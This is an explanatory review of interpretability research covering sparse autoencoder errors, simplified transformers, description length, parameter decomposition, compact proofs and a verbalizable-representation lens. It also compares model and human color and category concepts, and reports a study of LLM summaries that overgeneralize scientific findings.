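Information is present in an activation, relative to a given kind of decoder, if a decoder of that kind can recover it. The network uses the information on a task if changing only that information changes the network's answers. In this example, a probe could read a₁ perfectly although the output does not depend on it. To find out which coordinate the network uses, we can exchange a₁ between two inputs, which changes neither output, and then exchange a₂, which swaps the outputs. If a₁ and a₂ always rose and fell together in the recorded data, we could not use a probe to determine which of them the output depends on, but we could still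 do so by exchanging each one separately.

### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

Many researchers suspect that a language model's activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, each standing for one concept, drawn from a very large collection. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn that collection, called the dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths h:

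h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. One version keeps only the k largest, and another keeps each strength that exceeds a learned threshold. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², and some versions add a penalty on the number of active features. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

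This objective rewards reproducing the information in the activation, whether or not later layers use it. In the two-coordinate example, reproducing a₁ could reduce the average squared error by up to 99, while reproducing a₂ could reduce it by at most 1. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂ in the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the log loss on the next token rises.

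Researchers often report the quality of an autoencoder's reconstruction as the percentage of loss recovered, compared with removing the activation altogether. Suppose the model's loss is 2 nats normally, 10 with the activation removed, and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss, but the extra 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third (as a geometric average). The percentage is still high because removing the activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison.

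Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a related dispute over the right baseline. Wes Gurnee had found that reconstruction errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Follow-up work found no such difference when the comparison used changes in the direction from one real activation to another, so reconstruction errors don't seem unusually harmful compared with realistic changes.

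Engels and colleagues then studied the errors, using about 247,000 activations for each test on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error x − x̂ from the original activation x. On activations not used for fitting, the formula explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's size.

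Predictable errors aren't necessarily redundant. The formula takes the full activation x as input, so it can't recover the error from the reconstruction alone. If we keep only a₁ in the two-coordinate example, the error is a₂, which a linear formula predicts perfectly from x even though the output depends only on a₂. Engels and colleagues take the high predictability as a sign that autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain large sets of directions. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the reconstructions are just too short. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but the predicted error often pointed in quite a different direction from x.

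The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error behaved differently:

| Test | Predictable part | Unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary, same number of active features | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Variance that a new autoencoder trained on it fails to explain | 54% | 59% |
| How well a language model can explain the new features | About 5 points better | About 5 points worse |
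| Effect on the model's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

Engels and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a bigger autoencoder could find. The differences in the middle rows are modest, so the evidence for this is only moderate. But researchers can't dismiss the unpredictable part as noise, because adding it back improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest (last row).

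If the pattern in the first row continues, larger dictionaries alone will never reproduce the activations completely. The pattern held in the middle layers, where the researchers had the most autoencoders to compare. In some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, and allowing more active features per token also reduced it. Searching harder for the best combination of existing dictionary directions reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

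Larger autoencoders made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher can therefore use a smaller autoencoder, which takes less compute, to identify passages that a larger one is likely to describe badly. She would still need to check whether the information missing from those descriptions matters for the behavior she wants to explain.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

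A simplified description can also match a model on the inputs used to build it but fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so "([]" can continue with ")" but not "]". The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

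The trained models seemed to use a method that people can follow. The first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses these depths to find the most recent unmatched bracket. It does this with attention, which compares a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier position and reads mostly from the positions that match best.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

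1. They kept only the few directions that best account for the keys and queries in 1,000 training strings.
2. They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster.
3. They left the vectors alone but made the model read only from the best-matching position, which they call one-hot attention.

With only four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model disagreed with it considerably more often. Clustering led to a similar gap. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified model with eight directions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, including on cases that the original got right.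 Anyone relying on these descriptions would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did.

One-hot attention, by contrast, closely matched the original model except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. As a description, it therefore overstated the original's accuracy on those strings, although it might have been a useful improvement to the model.

The directions with the most variance captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These features were enough for familiar strings, but the original model also used finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones. As in the two-coordinate example, the output depended on low-variance information, but here only for some inputs. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplifications to a wider range of strings would close some of the gap. It might not close all of it, because a network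 can represent an important feature weakly even when the data include it.

Transformers trained to predict the next character of Java functions showed a smaller version of the problem. Simplified attention matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single attention head (one of several units in a layer that each compute their own attention) reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

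There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The effect therefore depends on the task. These experiments simplified one small component at a time, and simplifying a whole chain of components at once could cause larger errors. Friedman and colleagues compare their results with those of Hooker and colleagues, whose pruned image networks also lost the most accuracy on difficult examples.

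### The length of an explanation

We can usually make a description more accurate by making it longer, so accuracy alone doesn't tell us which description to prefer. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle, which also appears in Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

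L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

An existing autoencoder on GPT-2, an early language model, uses 65 active features per token (L), a dictionary of 25,000 features (D) and 7 bits for each feature's strength (B), which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activation numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. If the dictionary instead had a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them.) The ordinary autoencoder gives the shortest description with either figure, though the comparison slightly favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance. The totals also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which has about 19 million numbers even for the ordinary autoencoder.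 Those bits add little per token only when the sender describes many tokens.

The extreme dictionary shows why researchers can't simply minimize the number of active features. A less extreme problem is feature splitting, where an autoencoder uses several features for what a person would regard as one. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.20 features are active per token, and encoding which ones are active takes 0.94 bits. With separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both", the average falls to 0.19, but the encoding grows slightly to 0.95 bits. Minimizing the number of active features would therefore lead to the split, while minimizing description length would keep the original two features. If A and B always occurred together, a single feature for "both" would reduce the encoding to 0.47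 bits and would be better by either measure.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on the MNIST digits. The one with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which many digits share. Those with narrower dictionaries and more active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very wide dictionaries learned something close to whole digits. A person would probably find the strokes most natural, but the comparison used only one simple dataset.

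Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them. Otherwise, the reader might have to learn a separate rule for every combination of features.

Description length also doesn't determine which errors are acceptable. If we allow a 1% error in the two-coordinate example, the shortest description drops a₂ when the error is measured in the activation and a₁ when it is measured in the output. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow either kind of limit, so the user has to choose the one that fits the question.

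### Splitting up the weights

A list of features describes what a layer represents but not how the weights compute it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. Together these conditions aim for the shortest description of the network's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues demonstrated the method on toy models but had not yet scaled it to larger ones.

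*Interpretability in Parameter Space* estimated which components mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this by intervening on the components during training. A helper network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, and penalizes high values of g. If g = 0, the component can have any strength from zero to full, and the network's output should stay about the same.

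Random interventions can miss a rare but harmful combination. Suppose 20 components back each other up, and the output fails only when all of them fall below half strength. If every g is 0, all 20 fall below half strength in about one random draw in a million, so they could all look unimportant. The same mistake led the engineer in the copy case to delete both copies of X1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this with an adversarial search for the combinations that do the most damage. It also applies the method to a whole language model, while earlier work covered mostly toy models and parts of a larger model.

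In this approach, the unexplained part consists of components whose purpose researchers can't identify, or inputs that need too many components for anyone to follow. There is no leftover error, as there is with a sparse autoencoder, because the components have to add up to the original weights.

### Proofs that use the explanation

Both kinds of intervention test a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so they could measure each model's accuracy by running it on all of them. They then looked for shorter calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy.

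The researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. Each model has one layer of attention, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The model then copies that number to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

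A proof can use this explanation to skip work. Whatever the explanation leaves out, however, the proof must assume to be as harmful as it could possibly be. These were the results for some of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the models:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
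| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also replace the attention matrix with a simpler one | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers in the model that still have to be looked up for the proof after using the explanation. Running the model on every input uses no explanation, so it leaves the most unexplained dimensions. The second strategy needs about 4 million times fewer operations and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. It relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four.

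Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, but using more of the model's real structure could improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. The third and fourth strategies need about the same number of operations. Some quantities hardly vary from one input to another, so the third strategy calculates their averages and applies the worst-case assumption only to the small variation around them. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70%.

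The tightness of the guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. One simplification treats a large attention matrix as a single pattern that depends on the size of each number. This was nearly accurate, because the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were tighter for models that fit the simplification more closely.

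These models were almost perfect, so a guarantee of 70% understates their accuracy. Some of the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy comes from parts of the model that nobody has explained, and the rest comes from assuming that all the small errors push in the same harmful direction. For example, 100 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

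Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the attention matrix further. Replacing the whole matrix with a single pattern caused a small error. But when they separately simplified the matrices that multiply together to form it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel out. If so, a residual can be harmless in practice and still prevent a short proof.

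*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because either a poor explanation or the worst-case assumption could cause it. So far the method has been hard to apply outside toy models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the main advantage of a proof.

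### Separating present information from used information

For larger models, interventions are the more practical way to test which information matters. Researchers can remove a piece of information (ablation), replace it with the value from another input (a swap), or hold it at its original value while they change something else (clamping). Ablation shows whether the model still works without the information, but it can understate the information's importance if the model has a backup copy, and the altered activation may be unlike any the model normally produces. A swap shows whether the answer changes to match the new value, as it did when Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's location. Clamping shows whether one part of the activation affects the output through another.

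Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a study that combines all three. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for information that a model can put into words. Its "Jacobian lens" finds a direction in each layer's activations for every token in the vocabulary. The method calculates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, and averages this over 1,000 prompts. The researchers approximate an activation by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the sum the activation's J-space component.

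In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain. The researchers then tested whether the model used it.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with another, such as soccer with rugby. In a second experiment, they used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

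To compare the J-space component with the rest, they found each concept's full representation without using the lens, split it into the two parts, and swapped each part separately:

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New two-step answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions for the concepts | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component only | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
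| Everything else, with the J-space part clamped | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only about 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's representation in the first experiment and 10 to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last row also shows that much of the remainder's small effect passed through the J-space. For these tasks, keeping the high-variance part in a description and dropping the J-space would be the same mistake as keeping a₁.

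The first experiment is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so swapping them should change verbal answers. The researchers also rescaled the parts to the same size before swapping them, so the experiment measures each part's effect relative to its size, not its normal effect. The second experiment is better evidence that the model uses these directions to reason, because the model never has to output "spider".

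The lens probably misses some of the information it is meant to find, because it has directions only for single tokens and many concepts take several words to name. For some layers, the next layer amplified the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified the lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that those features are closer to the directions the model uses.

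The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. When they did this across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Removing these directions could therefore be admissible for a system that only classifies sentiment, but not for one that writes summaries.

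The other 90% of the variance can still be important. In another experiment, the model was given passages in a language such as Spanish, and the lens showed the language's name about equally often in four different tasks. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

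The lens's copy of the information about the language was present in every task, but the model used it only to name the language and to answer questions that depended on the name. The model could hardly have continued in Spanish without any information about the language, so it must have used another copy outside the J-space. When swapping a copy has no effect on a task, we can conclude that the model didn't rely on that copy for the task, but it may still need the information.

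## Comparisons with human concepts and human readers

A model can keep everything its task requires and still drop distinctions that people rely on. Comparing the model with people can reveal these losses. But people also discard most of what they perceive, and they don't all keep the same distinctions.

### How efficiently languages name colors

People can see far more colors than they have everyday words for. When someone calls something "blue", the listener can't tell whether it is the color of the sky or of a navy suit. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether languages merge colors efficiently. They used data from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 color chips, and added similar data for English.

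Their model applies the information bottleneck to a conversation. A speaker looks at a chip and forms an impression M, represented as a bell-shaped probability distribution over similar colors. Its width is roughly the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. The speaker chooses a word W, and an ideal listener infers how likely each color U is, given that word. The rate I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, I(W;U) is its accuracy, and β again sets the trade-off between them.

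For each language, the researchers found the β at which its vocabulary came closest to the theoretical limit. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a short companion paper, reports an average gap of 0.18 bits. Under a rival model that measures complexity by counting common color words, the average gap was 0.70.

A small gap would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary came that close. To check, they made 39 variants of each language's color vocabulary by shifting all the names sideways across the chart's 40 columns of hues. The shifts preserve the sizes and shapes of the categories on the chart but move their boundaries to different colors. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary had a better trade-off than all 39 variants. If the position of the boundaries didn't matter, we would expect this in about one language in 40.

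The best β was only slightly above 1 for every language. As β rises from there, the optimal vocabulary splits into more categories. This process partly matches an older theory of how color words evolve, in which languages first separate dark from light, then add red, then green and yellow, then blue. The optimal vocabularies also have soft boundaries between categories, so a language can be efficient even if its speakers disagree about what to call a greenish blue.

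This efficiency depends on how people see color and how often they need to mention each one. The model's distances between colors come from a standard map of human color perception, and its estimates of need come from the naming data themselves. To avoid circularity, Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated need from four fifths of the languages and tested the model on the rest. Researchers have since found near-optimal trade-offs in other parts of language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a paper on combining language with other inputs, lists as examples names for containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense.

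### Color names from language models

Language models learn from text written by people who use these efficient vocabularies, so we might expect them to reproduce the same color categories. An early test, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), gave GPT models the numerical codes that web pages use for colors and asked them to choose from 15 names. GPT-4 separated lighter and darker blues when the prompt was in Russian, as Russian speakers do. It matched English speakers well but imperfectly.

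Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models from six families on the 330 chips. The models received each color as three numbers or, if they could process pictures, as a colored square. Many used simpler naming systems than English and merged colors that English speakers name differently. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally matched English more closely. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 nearly matched it, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not. Two other models had categories less like those of English than like those of World Color Survey languages that have very little written text.

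A poor match doesn't prove that a model lacks the distinction. A model given only three numbers has to work out which color they describe before naming it, and it could fail at this step even if it represents the difference between navy and sky blue.

A good match is also hard to interpret, because a model could be repeating color descriptions from its training text. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore adapted an experiment in which people learned made-up color words. Their version starts with words randomly assigned to color chips. The model gets a small sample of chips with their words, then names all 330. Each later round uses a sample of the previous round's answers as its examples. Because each learner has to guess the words for most chips, the final naming system reflects the learners' own tendencies more than the random start.

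In the human version, 20 chains of 13 learners turned random vocabularies into regular, efficient ones. The models' vocabularies also became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of complexity found in people. The others ended up with simple systems that made few distinctions. Made-up words don't completely rule out copying, since a model could internally map "feglu" to "blue". Human learners could do the same, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair.

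### Everyday categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. They digitized three sets of ratings from 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants had judged how good an example each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

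The researchers took embeddings, the vectors that represent each item inside a model, from more than 40 language models. Some came from the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Others came from later layers, after the model had processed a short sentence such as "This is a robin." The researchers then used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, keeping the vectors in each cluster close to its center.

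Agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and equaled or beat models a hundred times its size. The results for the input layer are less clear, because the main text gives an average of about 0.45 but an appendix lists no language model above 0.29 and puts several near zero.

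The models matched people less well on typicality. For each item, the researchers measured how similar its vector was to the vector for the category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the result with the human ratings. These are some of the rank correlations for the largest dataset, which has 552 items:

| Model | Input layer | Layer that best matched human categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.35 | no later layers |
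| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that models preserve the boundaries between categories but lose much of the structure within them. In most of these models, the layer that best separated the categories was worse at ranking their members.

However, the low correlations don't show that the models have lost typicality. Similarity between two vectors is a very limited decoder because it combines everything the vectors encode, including grammar and word frequency, without giving more weight to the parts that concern typicality. A probe trained on the same vectors might recover the ratings much better. The simplest test would be to ask the model whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird.

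### Are human concepts less compressed?

Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items with a combined measure of compression and distortion:

L = I(X;C) + average squared distance from each item to the center of its group.

C is the group that contains item X, and lower scores are better. Clusters from the models' embeddings scored lower than human categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers inferred that language models compress aggressively, while people tolerate inefficient categories because they need them for more purposes, such as generalizing flexibly and reasoning about causes.

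This comparison is problematic because the distances in L come from the model's own embedding. Suppose an embedding gives each animal one number that mostly reflects where it lives: 0 for a robin, 1 for a bat, 9 for a whale and 10 for a trout. We can sort these animals into two pairs in different ways.

| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin with bat, whale with trout (k-means) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
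| Bat with whale, robin with trout (by whether they produce milk) | 1 | 20.5 | 21.5 |

Both groupings keep exactly 1 bit about the animal. The second scores far worse, yet it correctly separates the animals that produce milk from those that don't, while the first gives no information about this. K-means has an advantage because it minimizes the same distances that the score measures. The people in the 1970s experiments had never seen the models' embeddings, so their categories were almost certain to score worse wherever they differed from the clusters.

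The color study used distances from human perception, and by that measure human categories were close to optimal. People's categories can therefore look efficient or wasteful depending on whose distances we use. The two studies also measured different things. A person who calls two shades "blue" can still see the difference between them, so people can have an efficient vocabulary and still know much more detail than their words express.

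The idea that human concepts serve more purposes is still plausible. In the earlier medical example, a representation that supported two decisions needed more bits than one that supported either alone, so categories used for cooking, hunting and conversation might look wasteful if we scored them for only one of these uses. But Shani and colleagues take this explanation from earlier psychology and don't test it. People may also have inefficient categories because they inherited them from earlier speakers. A direct test would be to list the predictions people make from their categories, then check whether human categories support those predictions better than clusters with the same number of bits.

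Shani and colleagues also compared L with MMLU exam scores for 13 models and found no significant correlation (−0.20), which they offer as further evidence that compactness isn't the same as ability. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly strong link between better compression and higher scores. Conklin and colleagues did find such a link, using a different measure and 47 models.

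### Why agreement with people isn't proof

People tend to keep distinctions that they use, so if a model's categories match theirs, this is evidence that the model has preserved something that matters for human purposes. If the task scope includes talking to people, the model may even need to match their categories. For example, a shopping assistant that merges navy with sky blue will disappoint its customers.

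A representation that matches human concepts may still be wrong for some tasks. Two paints can look identical in daylight and different under a shop's lamps, because they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. A paint manufacturer needs to know this, but a representation could leave it out and still reproduce daylight color names perfectly. People also disagree about how to divide colors. Russian speakers separate two blues that English speakers merge, and both languages are close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, so neither vocabulary is the correct one.

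People's categories are sometimes wrong by the standards of the relevant field. One of Rosch's lists included the bat as an atypical bird. A model that correctly grouped the bat with other mammals would match this list less well.

A match with human concepts also doesn't show that a model processes them the way people do. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of small networks to play a color-identification game. The networks invented vocabularies that closely matched human languages in complexity and accuracy, but only when they had to communicate in separate symbols, as people do with words. The researchers concluded that efficient color naming is probably a general property of such communication and doesn't require human biology.

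### Summaries that drop qualifications

When a language model summarizes a scientific paper, the reader is the decoder. Suppose a study of 40 night-shift nurses reports, "In this sample, a short nap halved the number of errors." A summary might shorten this to "Short naps halve errors." A hospital manager who reads the original learns that naps helped those 40 nurses, but she needs further reason to expect the same for surgeons who work during the day. The summary seems to give her that reason because it states the result without limiting it to the sample.

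Now suppose a second study tested thousands of randomly chosen workers in many jobs and found the same effect throughout. "Short naps halve errors" would be a fair summary of this study, but a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which study it describes. The reader can learn from it that naps helped the people tested, but needs the omitted details to judge whether naps would help anyone else.

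Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two experts classified a text as generalized if its conclusions contained at least one of the following:

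- a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed with the experts. The table shows how many texts were generalized for the same 100 medical abstracts. The models received a request for a summary, either alone or with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

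| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

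Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might have made them more likely, but they didn't test this. They also report that newer models tended to do worse. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 clearly did, but with the simple request, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice as high as the originals', so the test may have been too small to detect a real increase.

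The errors were mostly in one direction. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o added a generalized conclusion to 48 of the 80 abstracts that had none, and removed one from only 3 of the 20 that had one. Random rewording would probably not produce such a difference. One possible cause is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would reward a model for leaving out qualifications.

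Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The expert summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than this odds ratio: if 30% of the expert summaries contained such a conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would. The comparison left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were among the closest to the originals, and writers such as university press officers, who may have more reason to exaggerate.

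Some of the changes that count as generalized matter much more than others. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, leaving out the doses, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass. In another case, the finding was that coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to "does not".

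Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims, so their rates measure how often summaries departed from the source, not how often they were false. They collected the last summaries in March 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the rates may not apply to current systems. They also didn't test what readers concluded. A doctor who knows that most trials last only a few months might supply the missing time limit herself, while a patient might not. Researchers could test this by giving the original to some readers and the summary to others, then asking both groups which patients the result applies to.
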